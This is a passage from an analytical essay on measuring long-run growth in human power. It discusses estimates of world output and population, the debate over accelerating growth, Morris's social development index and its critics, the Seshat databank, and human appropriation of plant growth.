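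Roodman rejects DeLong's method. During the period DeLong used, people were escaping the old pattern in which population growth cancelled out every gain, so there is little reason to expect the same relationship in the millennia when that pattern held. The method's results also fit poorly with Maddison's later estimates, which have income per head falling slightly, from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000, while the method has it rising from $404 to $494.

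Roodman's own series is simpler. He assumes an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BCE, uses Maddison's figures from 1 CE onwards, and fills the gaps before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. As a result, his estimate of income per head falls between 1300 and 1400, though historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer.

In this series, GWP grew from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, a factor of 46,000, compared with roughly 18,000 for energy. Population accounts for about 70 per cent of the logarithmic growth in GWP, close to its share for energy. But GWP provides little independent evidence about the early Holocene, because its early values are population estimates multiplied by an assumed income that hardly changes. Any error in those estimates therefore changes GWP by the same factor.

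Researchers also disagree about how much output has grown since 1800. DeLong published a version of his series with an extra fourfold growth since then, to allow for goods that did not exist before. He said he would be extremely unhappy if he could spend his income only on things that people already made in 1800. Newberry prefers the series without this adjustment, partly because DeLong admits that the number four is arbitrary, and partly because people get used to new goods and may not live better for having them. The second reason concerns welfare, but a measure of capacity ought to give some weight to antibiotics and aeroplanes, which nobody could buy in 1800, whether or not they make anyone happier. Roodman objects that goods also improved before 1800 and nobody knows by how much, which seems a stronger argument against the adjustment.

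### Has growth been accelerating all along?

The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Its growth rate has therefore risen, since an economy that grows by a fixed percentage each year always takes the same time to double. Researchers disagree about whether the rate rose continuously as the economy got larger or jumped once or twice.

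The theory behind continuous acceleration is that more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. An idea differs from a field or a plough in that everyone can use it at once, so a larger population benefits from each discovery more widely. In its simplest form the theory is an equation for the growth rate:

growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B is the strength of the "scale effect". If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever y doubles.

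If B is above 0, the equation makes the economy infinite in a finite time. Suppose B is 1 and the first doubling takes 1,000 years. The next takes 500, the one after that 250, and so on. These times add up to 2,000 years, so the economy becomes infinite after 2,000 years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to world population and, evidently as a joke, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, nevertheless find that the equation describes about 290 years of the industrial era very well, before the pattern reversed about six decades ago.

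The economist Michael Kremer tested the theory in 1993 on population estimates going back a million years, and found B to be about 1.2. Roodman used GWP since 10,000 BCE and a model that allows for random shocks, and found a value of 0.55. On his estimate, an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast. His model also projects that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047, though he recognises that infinite output is physically impossible.

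Roodman's model fits the long-run series well, but the last two centuries less well. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the histories he simulated after fitting the model only to data from before each date. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. He concludes that the 19th century probably did break with the past. Another difficulty, which Davidson (2021) raises in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, is that output per head in the richest economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Davidson thinks the theory can accommodate this, because from the 19th century onwards people in rich countries stopped having more children as output rose.

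Garfinkel (2020) makes a more basic objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, arguing that the early data are too poor to reveal any trend. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He agrees that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as acceleration over ten thousand years.

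A small error in the population estimate for 1 CE would be enough to remove the early acceleration. With HYDE's estimate of 232 million, population grew by 0.040 per cent a year over the previous ten millennia and by 0.055 per cent a year from then until 1700. If the true figure was 330 million, which is still within the published range, the rates become 0.043 and 0.034 per cent, which means growth slowed. Roodman gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones, which helps with random errors but not with a mistake that every author copied.

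According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth rates in DeLong's series rise roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. But DeLong calculated ancient incomes from population growth, so some of that relationship probably results from his method.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for 1 CE to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. He thought this mattered less than Garfinkel did, because the best data are those since 1500, and they show growth speeding up over several centuries, which does not look like a single jump between two steady rates. He added that the belief in sudden revolutions comes from the same guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts. Roodman objected, in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals 1, when the theory requires only that B is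 greater than 0. He also said he found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes.

Garfinkel seems right that the evidence before 1500 can't settle the matter, and Christiano seems right that discarding it doesn't favour a single jump either. For measuring power, the dispute mostly affects what role we assign to population growth. The theory implies that the crowded farming villages of the middle Holocene helped bring about the industrial revolution, because they contained more people who could have ideas. If Garfinkel is right, they may have contributed little beyond their own numbers. The answer hardly changes the overall growth factor, since halving that factor would remove only one of the 15 or so doublings in GWP since 10,000 BCE.

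### Can a total act?

Total energy use does reasonably well on breadth, since more people with more fuel can do more kinds of things. It does badly on false positives, because a population can use a lot of energy and still have little power. The world has more than a billion cattle, which do not even decide where they graze. By the standard rule for resting energy use, a 500-kilogram cow uses about 7,400 kcal a day, so a billion of them use nearly 300 times as much energy as all the people of 10,000 BCE did.

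Totals are also a poor guide to who wins wars. Britain defeated China in the war that began in 1839, even though China had more than ten times as many people and Britain's advantage in energy use per head was far too small to offset that.

Part of the explanation is that people living near subsistence need most of their energy to stay alive. Suppose one kingdom has 10 million people who each use 6,000 kcal a day, another has 3 million who each use 15,000, and everyone needs 5,000 to stay fed, housed and working. The first kingdom uses more energy in total, 60 billion kcal a day against 45 billion, but it has only 10 billion to spare for armies, ships or canals, while the second has 30 billion.

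Spare energy also has to be under someone's control to count as power. In 10,000 BCE, people in Australia, the Americas and Eurasia did not know that the others existed, so nobody could have used their combined energy for anything. Roodman suggests that the world's regions became significantly integrated in about 1500, so for most of the Holocene "humanity's total power" was the sum of the power of several separate populations. Even now, as Konya and colleagues point out, control of energy is very uneven and tends to lie with institutions such as governments and companies.

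Some kinds of power, however, do not need a single agent. Ten thousand farmers who each clear a field remove as much forest as a king who orders the same clearing, and the animals there lose their habitat either way. A total can therefore matter for human power over other species even when nobody directs the activity it measures.

When no one directs humanity's total power, people cannot collectively stop what they are doing with it. Governments agreed in 1992 to limit the build-up of greenhouse gases, but the Energy Institute reports that carbon dioxide emissions from energy rose by another 1.1 per cent in 2025, to 35.8 billion tonnes.

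## Morris's social development index

Energy figures, whether per person or in total, leave out how people organise themselves, what they know and how well they fight. Ian Morris built his social development index to combine these three traits with energy capture in a single score for each society.

Morris defines social development as everything people have worked out, from farming methods to institutions and beliefs, that lets them feed, clothe and house themselves, raise children, explain the world, settle disputes, gain power over other communities and stop other communities from gaining power over them. He shortens this to a society's ability to get things done. The definition covers capacity and control over other people, but not control over animals, so a society would not score higher for killing every wolf in its territory.

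### Why Morris built it

Historians have argued since the 18th century about why a few nations around the North Atlantic came to dominate the world. Morris divides their answers into two groups. Long-term lock-in theories trace Western dominance to something ancient, such as culture or climate. According to short-term accident theories, East and West were much alike until about 1800, when luck gave the West the power of fossil fuels. Both kinds of theory depend on how developed each region was at different dates, but their supporters defined development differently and often failed to address each other's arguments. Morris wanted numbers that would show which region was ahead, and when.

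This purpose explains some features that would be odd in a general measure of human power. The index covers only East and West because, in Morris's judgement, only East Asia has scored above the West at any time since the Ice Age. It also uses as few traits as possible, since extra detail would obscure the comparison.

Morris modeled his index on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. A country can't score more than 1.0 on the UN index, so that index is better for ranking countries in a given year than for following growth over millennia. Morris also combined a few measurable traits but dropped the upper limit.

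Each trait in the index has to meet six requirements. It must be relevant to social development and mean the same thing in every culture, which rules out the quality of a society's literature. It must be independent of the other traits, so an index that already included a state's population and total wealth should not add its wealth per head. There must also be enough evidence, experts must roughly agree on what it shows, and collecting it must not take too long. Morris chose energy capture per person, organization, war-making capacity and information technology.

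### The formula

Each trait earns 250 points multiplied by its value and divided by the highest value that East or West reached in 2000. The index is the sum of the four:

score = 250 × (E/E₂₀₀₀ + C/C₂₀₀₀ + W/W₂₀₀₀ + I/I₂₀₀₀)

E is energy capture per person, C is the population of the largest city, W is war-making capacity and I is information technology. In 2000, the average Japanese captured 104,000 kcal a day and the average American 230,000, so the East scored 113 points for energy and the West 250.

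A region that led on all four traits in 2000 would have scored 1,000. Neither region did, because the United States, in the West, led on three traits and Japan, in the East, led on the fourth, the size of the largest city. The West scored 906 and the East 565. Scores for years after 2000 can exceed 1,000, and Morris expects both regions to reach at least 5,000 by 2100.

Morris gives the traits equal weight, as the anthropologist Raoul Naroll did in the first modern index of this kind, published in 1956, because neither saw an obvious reason to favour one trait over another. Morris adds that even a good reason for unequal weights would be unlikely to apply equally to both regions for 16,000 years.

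### City size as a stand-in for organization

Morris uses the population of each region's largest city as a proxy for organization, which nobody can measure directly. Archaeologists and anthropologists have long found that societies with larger settlements tend to have more complex organization. From the earliest written records until the 20th century, the world's largest city was always a centre of government, so its size partly reflected what a state could manage.

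Tokyo, with 26.7 million people in 2000, scores the full 250 points, so each point represents 106,800 residents. Çatalhöyük, in what is now Turkey, had perhaps 3,000 people in 6000 BCE and scores 0.03. Uruk in Mesopotamia scores 0.42 for its 45,000 people in 3000 BCE, Rome scores 9.36 for a million in 1 CE, and London scores 61.8 for 6.6 million in 1900.

Population estimates for early cities often come from multiplying area by a plausible density. The historian Tertius Chandler put Baghdad at 900,000 people in 900 CE, but Morris rejects this because it implies more than 1,000 people per hectare, when large preindustrial cities rarely had even 200. He thinks the largest Western city at that date was Cordoba, with about 175,000. If Chandler were right, the Western score would rise from 29 to 36, which is a large change but still below the East's 39.

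City size is a poor measure of social organisation in some cases. London in 1800 scores slightly lower than ancient Rome, though it is hard to believe that Britain was then less organised than Roman society. Mexico City and São Paulo were both larger than New York in 2000, and Morris excludes them only because they lie outside his Western core. Washington, the US capital, was not among the world's 30 largest cities. Morris acknowledges that economic forces did more than political ones to determine city size in the 20th century.

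When a questioner suggested in 2013 that a huge city might be a sign of poor organization, Morris replied that ancient Rome was a "dysfunctional nightmare", but that no earlier society could have kept a million people alive in one place. This is a good argument that a large city is evidence of a minimum level of organization. A society without such a city isn't necessarily less organized, since it may have had no reason to build one.

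### How information technology earns its points

The score for information technology combines how many people could use the technology with how good it was. Morris estimates the percentage of men with full, medium and basic skills in reading, writing and arithmetic. Full skill means handling connected prose or more advanced mathematics, and basic skill means writing a name or doing very simple sums. Each per cent of men with full skills adds 0.5 points, compared with 0.25 for medium skills and 0.15 for basic skills. Morris then estimates women's score as a fraction of men's and adds the two.

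Morris multiplies the points for skills by a number for the speed and reach of the technology. This multiplier is 0.01 for everything before electrical media, 0.05 for the electrical media of 1900 and 2.5 for the electronic media that Americans had in 2000. The United States in 2000 gets 50 points for men and 50 for women, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives 250. Japan in 1900 gets 30 points for skills, but its technology was still mostly pre-electrical, so its final score is 0.3.

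Before electricity, no society could score more than 1 point out of 250, even if every adult read and wrote fluently. Morris does not raise the multiplier for printing. He argues that printing mainly produced more and cheaper texts, and that doubling the multiplier for the centuries of printing would barely change the results.

The multipliers are guesses. Morris's "sense" from reading histories of the media is that capacity grew 50-fold in the 20th century. He also considered a version of Moore's law in which the cost-effectiveness of storing and retrieving information has doubled every 18 months since 1950. Projecting that rate backward from the West's 250 points in 2000 would put its 1970 score below 0.01, the smallest he records. He calls this ridiculous because information technology at the time of the first moon landing was advanced enough to measure.

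Morris gives no points for speech or memory. He reasons that people in all oral cultures have the same kind of brain, so their abilities cancel out in a comparison of East and West. This reasoning works less well for measuring growth over time. Foragers who remembered the plants, animals and water sources of a large territory had useful information, and giving them a zero exaggerates later growth.

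### What the West scored in 1 CE

The table shows how the Western scores for 1 CE and 2000 break down in Morris's figures.

| Trait | Score in 1 CE | Share of total in 1 CE | Score in 2000 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 33.78 | 78.0% | 250 | 7.4 |
| Organization | 9.36 | 21.6% | 156.37 | 16.7 |
| War-making capacity | 0.12 | 0.3% | 250 | 2,083 |
| Information technology | 0.04 | 0.1% | 250 | 6,250 |
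| Total | 43.30 | 100% | 906.37 | 20.9 |

Energy supplies more than three-quarters of the score for 1 CE. Roman military capacity and information technology together contribute 0.16 points, less than another 20,000 residents in the city of Rome would have added. This is because the index scores each trait relative to its highest value in 2000. Weapons and information technology had improved so much by then that earlier levels score close to zero, while Roman energy use per person was still more than an eighth of the American level in 2000.

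*Developing Scales of Development* (Currie 2014), a review essay on Morris's 2013 book, makes the same criticism. The traits have equal weight in theory, but energy generally supplies 75 per cent or more of the total score. It supplied 82 per cent of the Western score in 1800, 59 per cent in 1900 and 28 per cent in 2000. The index is therefore an energy series with some city size added for nearly the whole Holocene, and the four traits count about equally only in the last century.

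### Sums and geometric means

The West's total score grew 21-fold between 1 CE and 2000, but this figure depends on which year sets the scale. Suppose Morris had given the West 250 points for each trait in 1 CE and scored later societies relative to that. The West in 2000 would have received 1,850 points for energy, about 4,200 for its largest city, 521,000 for war-making capacity and 1.56 million for information technology. Its total would have grown nearly 2,100-fold, from 1,000 to about 2.1 million, from the same underlying estimates.

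A geometric mean avoids this problem. Instead of adding the four scores, one multiplies them and takes the fourth root:

- 1 CE: ⁴√(33.78 × 9.36 × 0.12 × 0.04) ≈ 1.11
- 2000: ⁴√(250 × 156.37 × 250 × 250) ≈ 222

The growth factor is now about 200, whichever year is used to set the scale. Doubling any one trait raises the result by 19 per cent, whatever that trait's starting value. This is closer to what equal weighting should mean when measuring growth.

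The geometric mean is also more sensitive to the guesses. If information technology improved 500-fold in the 20th century instead of 50-fold, its score for 1 CE would drop from 0.04 to 0.004. Morris's total for that date would hardly change, but growth in the geometric mean would rise from 200-fold to about 356-fold. The sum is stable partly because it gives almost no weight to the traits that are hardest to measure.

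The geometric mean also cannot measure growth from the start of the Holocene, because a single zero makes the whole product zero, and the West scores zero for weapons and information technology before the fourth millennium BCE. The sum can, and it grew 166-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2000. But the whole score for 10,000 BCE, 5.45 points, comes from energy. If Morris had added a fifth trait that started at zero and reached 250, the sum would have grown 212-fold, even if the new trait largely repeated the others. The long-run growth of the index therefore depends partly on how many traits he chose.

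The choice of method matters less for Morris's own comparison of East and West. Currie reports that Morris took logarithms of the scores before adding them, which has much the same effect as a geometric mean, and found basically the same pattern. Recomputing his 2010 scores with a geometric mean partly supports this. The East still takes the lead in the sixth century, but the West regains it between 1600 and 1700, rather than in 1773 as in Morris's sum. The earlier date matters for the accident theories because the West then had better guns and more readers but did not yet have the steam engine.

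### Would energy alone do?

Morris considers dropping the other traits, since energy dominates the total, and accepts much of the argument for doing so. He describes organization, war-making and information technology as ways of using energy, and agrees that most traits overlap heavily for most of history. An index of energy alone would still put the West ahead for about 90 per cent of the time since the Ice Age and the East ahead from roughly 550 to 1750.

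Morris keeps the other traits because they began to grow far faster than energy after the industrial revolution. City size diverged from energy even earlier. Between 200 and 700 CE, energy per person in the Western core fell by less than a fifth, while the largest Western city shrank by more than 85 per cent. The energy figures alone would understate how much of the Roman state had collapsed.

However, the overlap conflicts with Morris's requirement that traits be independent, and it makes the index weak evidence for the energy series. The estimate that Romans captured 31,000 kcal a day makes up most of the Roman score, so the score cannot be used to confirm it. If the estimate were 12,000 kcal, close to what Smil's later figure for firewood would suggest, the Western total for 1 CE would be about 23 points instead of 43, and growth since then would be 40-fold instead of 21-fold.

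City size offers a partial check that does not depend on energy. Currie considers it probably the most objective and best-measured of the four traits, and finds that city size alone gives nearly the same history. The West had the larger cities until after the fall of Rome, China had them from about 600 to 1800, and London was the largest in 1900. So the order in which East and West led probably does not depend on the disputed energy figures, though the amount of growth does.

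### Moving cores and guessed numbers

Currie calls Morris's moving core regions "ingenious and rather elegant", but notes that Morris does not always keep to them. For 1500 and 1600, the Western core is the Atlantic coast of Europe, yet the largest Western cities in the index are Cairo and Constantinople. Currie doubts that this affects the overall picture, and the figures support this view, since each city adds less than 4 points to a score of more than 33.

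For a history of power, the more serious problem is that a moving core hides collapses. Rome's population shrank from perhaps 800,000 in 400 CE to between 20,000 and 40,000 by about 600. If the index had stayed with Rome, the score for organization would have fallen by at least 95 per cent. The score fell by 81 per cent because Morris was scoring Constantinople by then.

Morris compares building the index to "chainsaw art". He defends his many guesses by arguing that a number at least makes a guess explicit, so a critic can replace it and see what changes.

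Eric Jones, an economic historian who reviewed the 2013 book for EH.Net, admires this candour but doubts that the approach works. Most academics lack the resources to replace Morris's evidence, so the invitation to do so means less than it appears to. Jones also questions whether turning one person's reading of the sources into numbers improves on a careful narrative. He quotes the economist Frank Knight's advice that those who can't measure should "measure anyhow", and sees a fair amount of that in the index. Gregory Clark, whose account of living standards Morris rejects, is more favourable. In a line that Princeton University Press uses to promote the book, he applauds its thinking about how to measure what earlier societies could do.

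Jones also warns that errors may multiply rather than add. This is clearly right within a trait. The score for information technology is a product of several estimates, so if three of them are each 30 per cent too high, the score is 120 per cent too high. But for any date before 1900, such an error would have a negligible effect on the total score, because information technology contributes so little to it.

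### What the error tests can show

Morris is sure that his index contains errors, so he tests whether they are large enough to change the history that needs explaining. He raises every Western score by 10 per cent and lowers every Eastern score by 10 per cent, then does the reverse, and repeats both tests with 20 per cent.

The main pattern survives a 10 per cent change in the scores. If the West's scores are raised, the East still leads for seven centuries. If the East's scores are raised, the West still leads for 56 per cent of the time since the Ice Age, compared with 92.5 per cent in Morris's actual estimates. The pattern does not survive a 20 per cent change, since the West then leads throughout if its scores are raised, and the East leads for 90 per cent of the time if its scores are raised.

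Morris then argues that the errors can't be that large, because the altered scores would imply absurd results. One version puts the West in 1 CE only 5 points behind industrial Japan in 1900. In the other, the West does not catch up with the East until 1828 and loses its lead in 2003. He concludes that his margin of error is probably below 10 per cent and definitely below 20.

Jones objects that Morris relies here on ordinary historical judgement to decide which scores are possible, when the index was supposed to settle arguments that such judgement could not. The objection is fair, though an extreme comparison like Rome with industrial Japan is much easier to judge than the close ones the index is for. Currie adds that the scale is so arbitrary, and the sources so varied, that it is hard to know whether 10 or 20 per cent is a realistic error. He also points out that Morris set some scores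 by comparing East and West directly, which builds part of the answer into the index.

Morris's 2010 tables also contain an arithmetic error. The East's four traits for 1700 add up to 42.29, but the table gives the total as 45.29. This 7 per cent error is well within the range he tested, but correcting it cuts the East's lead over the West from 4.3 points to 1.3 just before the West overtook the East.

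These tests are nearly irrelevant to the growth of human power. Raising every Western score by 20 per cent changes the West's position relative to the East but not its growth factor, because the earlier and later values rise by the same proportion. An error in the early scores alone would change the growth factor, and one disputed estimate can nearly double it, as in the Roman case.

### Seshat's single dimension of complexity

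A group of researchers including Currie built Seshat: Global History Databank to avoid relying on one person's judgement. Specialists on different regions and periods help to record the features of past societies in the databank. Currie explains that it deliberately includes overlapping variables, which Morris tried to avoid. If the evidence for one variable is missing at some date, as often happens, a related variable can stand in for it.

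In 2018 the Seshat team published an analysis of 414 societies from 30 regions over the last 10,000 years. They coded 51 variables and grouped them into nine characteristics, including social scale, economy, government and information systems. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several measures that captures the most variation between cases. A single component captured about three-quarters of the variation in the nine characteristics. Societies with larger populations also tended to have more elaborate governments and better ways of keeping records, and the relationship was similar in different parts of the world.

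This result gives some support to Morris's decision to reduce a society to one number, because a single score would have carried little information about any of the characteristics if they had varied independently. The result is based on 30 regions instead of two, and its weights come from the data instead of an assumption that all traits matter equally.

The result is less striking than it looks. Population, government and record-keeping all tended to grow over the last 10,000 years, and things that grow together will be correlated whether or not they depend on one another. Many of the 414 societies are also successive stages in the history of the same region, so they are not independent cases. Where researchers fill gaps by using related variables, the filled values will tend to match those variables, which makes the characteristics look more closely connected than the evidence alone would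 show.

Currie's criticism of Morris applies here too. A single dimension cannot show whether societies took different routes to the same score, and it discards information that might explain why they changed. The Inca, for instance, governed a large empire but kept records on knotted cords instead of in writing, and a single complexity score would not show this unusual combination. The remaining quarter of the variation includes such differences.

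Seshat's component also can't replace the index as a measure of power. None of the nine characteristics is energy use or military strength, so a high score means that a society was large and complex, not necessarily that it could defeat a simpler neighbour. The component has no natural zero either. The average society in the sample scores zero and simpler ones score below it, so the ratio of a later score to an earlier one is meaningless. Seshat can rank the Roman Empire above an early farming village, but it can't provide a growth factor to compare with Morris's 21 or the 200 that his own figures give with a geometric mean.

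## The human share of plant growth

Morris's index and the Seshat databank compare human societies with one another, so neither measures how human power over other species has grown. One way to measure human power over land animals is to estimate how much of yearly plant growth people take or prevent, since nearly all land animals depend on plants for food, directly or through their prey.

Plants use sunlight to turn carbon dioxide and water into organic compounds. They use some of these compounds to stay alive, and the rest becomes new leaves, wood, roots and seeds. Net primary production (NPP) is the amount of new plant matter produced in a year. Ecologists measure it in tonnes of carbon, which makes up a little under half of dry plant matter.

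Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) is the part of potential growth that people harvest, burn or prevent through land use. Potential growth means what natural vegetation would produce on the same land, in the same climate, if nobody used it. Haberl, Erb and Krausmann (2014), in *Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production*, give two equivalent ways to calculate it:

HANPP = harvest + growth lost through land use

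HANPP = potential growth − growth that remains for other species

The results are equal because every tonne of potential growth is either lost, harvested or left behind. "Harvest" here covers crops, timber and the grass that livestock eat, but also the roots of felled trees and the plants that burn in fires people start.

### One field in two years

The table shows a hypothetical one-hectare field of average cropland, on land where natural vegetation would grow 5 tonnes of carbon a year. *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013) provides the world averages for cropland used here. All figures are in tonnes of carbon a year.

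| | 1910 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential growth | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Growth lost through land use | 2.45 | 1.05 |
| Actual growth | 2.55 | 3.95 |
| Harvest | 2.05 | 3.45 |
| Left for other species | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HANPP | 4.50 | 4.50 |

Cropland loses some potential growth because crops have a short season and a single crop uses light and soil less fully than a mixture of wild plants. Better yields reduced this loss from 49 per cent of potential growth in 1910 to 21 per cent in 2005. The farmer of 2005 harvests 68 per cent more than the farmer of 1910, but HANPP is 90 per cent of potential growth in both years. The extra harvest comes from growth that the older crops never produced, so as much is left for other species as before.

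### How the definition changes the share

Researchers have not always defined the human share in this way. In 1986 the ecologist Peter Vitousek and three colleagues published three estimates for the 1970s, each based on a different definition. Haberl and colleagues list them as follows.

| What counts as appropriated | Billion tonnes of carbon a year | Share of potential growth |
|---|---|---|
| Plant matter that people and livestock consume, plus timber | 2.6 | 3% |
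| Also everything else that grows on cropland and plantations, logging waste, land clearing and fires | 20.3 | 27% |
| Also growth lost through land conversion | 29.5 | 39% |

The highest estimate is eleven times the lowest in tonnes, though all three are for the same planet in the same decade. The field illustrates how different definitions produce this gap. If people and livestock consume 2 tonnes of its 2005 harvest, the human share is 40 per cent on the lowest definition, 79 per cent on the intermediate one and 100 per cent on the highest. HANPP, at 90 per cent, is lower than the highest because it excludes the half tonne that weeds, insects and soil life still get from the field.

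In 2001 another group repeated the intermediate calculation and concluded that the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 55 per cent. Haberl and colleagues reply that this group relied on global averages and ignored detailed maps that already existed. When researchers recalculated all three of Vitousek's estimates for the year 2000 with much better data, they got similar results. Haberl and colleagues are defending a measure they helped to develop, but the recalculation suggests that most of the disagreement comes from definitions.

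The definitions measure different things, so abandoning the measure because they vary, as some critics suggest, seems too harsh. The definition that gives the lowest figure shows how much plant matter people use, which bears on capacity. HANPP shows how much less other species have than they would without people, which is closer to control over others.

In 2000, lost growth made up about 40 per cent of HANPP and harvest the other 60 per cent. People used only two-thirds of the harvest. Of the part they used, 60 per cent went to animal feed and 14 per cent was plants that people ate directly, equal to about 6 per cent of all HANPP.

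### Why the share grew more slowly than population

Krausmann and colleagues estimated HANPP at nine dates between 1910 and 2005, using data for up to 161 countries. They estimated potential growth with a computer model of vegetation. They took harvests from farming and forestry statistics, and filled gaps in 1910 and 1930 using figures from countries that had reported them. Nobody records how much grass animals eat, so they calculated how much feed the world's livestock needed and subtracted the feed that farmers supplied.

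They found that HANPP rose from 6.9 to 14.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or from 13 to 25 per cent of potential growth. The share grew less than the tonnage (1.9-fold against 2.1-fold) because potential growth also rose, mainly as extra carbon dioxide in the air helped plants grow. Under other assumptions about harvests, soil erosion and deforestation, the tonnage increased by 99 to 129 per cent, so the rough doubling looks fairly secure. Over the same period, population grew almost fourfold and economic output 17-fold.

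HANPP per person therefore fell. The world had about 1.75 billion people in 1910 and 6.5 billion in 2005:

- 1910: 6.9 billion tonnes ÷ 1.75 billion people ≈ 3.9 tonnes each
- 2005: 14.8 billion tonnes ÷ 6.5 billion people ≈ 2.3 tonnes each

Nearly all of this fall came after 1950, when the figure was still 3.7 tonnes. Better yields accounted for about half of it. Early in the century, each tonne harvested involved about 2.1 tonnes of HANPP, because farmland produced much less plant growth than the vegetation it replaced. By 2005, this had fallen to 1.6 tonnes.

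The other half came from a smaller harvest per person. By these ratios, it fell from about 1.9 tonnes in 1910 to 1.4 in 2005, even though food production per head has risen by about 20 per cent since 1961 in most of the world. People burned less wood as they switched to coal, oil and gas. Tractors replaced horses and oxen, which had needed a great deal of land. In Austria before 1950, feeding working animals took 15 to 20 per cent of all farmland. Livestock farming also became more efficient. In 1961 animals grazed 29 tonnes of plants for every tonne of animal products, compared with 17 tonnes in 2005.

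The fall of two-fifths in HANPP per person therefore does not show that people became less powerful. Comparisons between regions are just as misleading. In 2005 HANPP per person was 5.8 tonnes in Latin America, 3.5 in the Western industrial countries and 1.3 in Asia. Latin America came first largely because it exported a lot of food and raised cattle on poor pasture where forest had stood.

### Before the 20th century

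Estimates for earlier centuries depend much more on models. Stenzel, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *biospheremetrics v1.0.2*, simulated land use and plant growth since 1500 and found that HANPP was below about 2 billion tonnes a year until 1700. Using HYDE's estimate of 592 million people in 1700, HANPP was at most 3.4 tonnes per person, roughly the same as in the early 20th century.

Many large plant-eaters had recently died out when the Holocene began, so people had fewer competitors for plant growth. According to *Agricultural net primary production in relation to that liberated by the extinction* (2010), the lost animals had eaten about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or 2.5 per cent of all plant growth on land. That amount would have been enough for human farming until about 320 years ago (range 250 to 500 years). People now use about six times as much. *Changing NPP consumption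 patterns in the Holocene* (Doughty, 2016) puts the share freed by the extinctions at 2.2 to 5.3 per cent.

"Freed" is a slightly misleading word, since insects, fungi and smaller animals presumably ate what the large animals no longer did. The freed growth was also often far from where farmers were clearing land. As late as 1850 some remained in the western United States, South America and Australia, where it couldn't feed animals in China whose forests had become rice fields. So we can't conclude from the world total that early farmers took nothing from wild animals.

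Doughty also estimated that in 1850 people worldwide, with their crops and livestock, began to consume more plant growth than all wild mammals. The date is approximate, since Doughty (2015), a conference abstract of the same title, had given a range of 1700 to 1850. Even 1700 is some 10,000 years after farming began, so by this comparison people consumed less plant growth than wild mammals for most of the Holocene.

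### The planetary boundary and the newest estimates

HANPP has recently become part of the planetary boundaries framework, in which scientists set limits for nine processes that keep the Earth in roughly its Holocene condition. The University of Copenhagen (2023) reported that Katherine Richardson and colleagues proposed HANPP as one of two measures of human pressure on living things. They estimated that people appropriate about 30 per cent of the energy that was available to support biodiversity before the industrial revolution.

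*Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for 2025. It places the boundary at 10 per cent of preindustrial NPP and the start of the high-risk zone at 20 per cent. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* puts the boundary at 5.5 billion tonnes, out of a Holocene total of 55 billion. According to Krausmann's figures, people had passed the boundary by 1910.

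The newest percentages differ from Krausmann's 25 per cent, and from one another, partly because they have different denominators.

| Estimate | Year | HANPP (billion tonnes of carbon) | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krausmann and colleagues | 2005 | 14.8 | Potential growth in 2005 | 25% |
| The same tonnage | 2005 | 14.8 | Holocene growth of 55 billion tonnes | 27% |
| Stenzel and colleagues, simple sum | 2016 | over 13 | Modelled growth in the 16th century | over 20% |
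| Stenzel and colleagues, absolute values | 2016 | about 15 | Modelled growth in the 16th century | nearly 25% |
| Sakschewski and colleagues | 2025 | about 16.5 (implied) | Preindustrial growth | 30% |

Potential growth is higher today than in preindustrial times, so the same tonnage is a smaller share of it. Stenzel and colleagues prefer the fixed preindustrial baseline because they see the extra growth as the living world's response to rising carbon dioxide, which people should not count as theirs to use. This reasoning makes sense for a safety limit but matters less for measuring power. The choice of baseline changes the result by only about two percentage points, as the first two rows show.

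A second difference is how to count land where people have raised growth above its natural level, mostly by irrigation. Lost growth is negative there, and HANPP can be too. In a simple sum, irrigated desert cancels out cleared forest elsewhere. Stenzel and colleagues mostly treat the negative values as positive, on the grounds that irrigation and fertiliser also put pressure on ecosystems. Their totals also leave out fires that people start, which made up about 12 per cent of HANPP in 2000. Adding these fires would give about 15 to 17 billion tonnes, which is consistent with the 30 per cent estimate.

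Total plant growth (NPP) is uncertain too, because nobody can measure it directly across a whole continent. Satellite data suggest that world NPP hardly changed between 1982 and 2009, but in the vegetation model used in many HANPP studies it rose from 55 to 59 billion tonnes between 1980 and 2005.

*Breaching planetary boundaries* (Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 per cent of the world's land is past a local boundary and 38 per cent is at high risk. These are shares of land area, so they do not conflict with a 30 per cent share of growth. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Biointegrity data viewer* gives the local limits for HANPP as 5 and 23 per cent of Holocene growth. Stenzel and colleagues also used a second measure, which scores how far an ecosystem's vegetation, water, carbon and nitrogen have changed.

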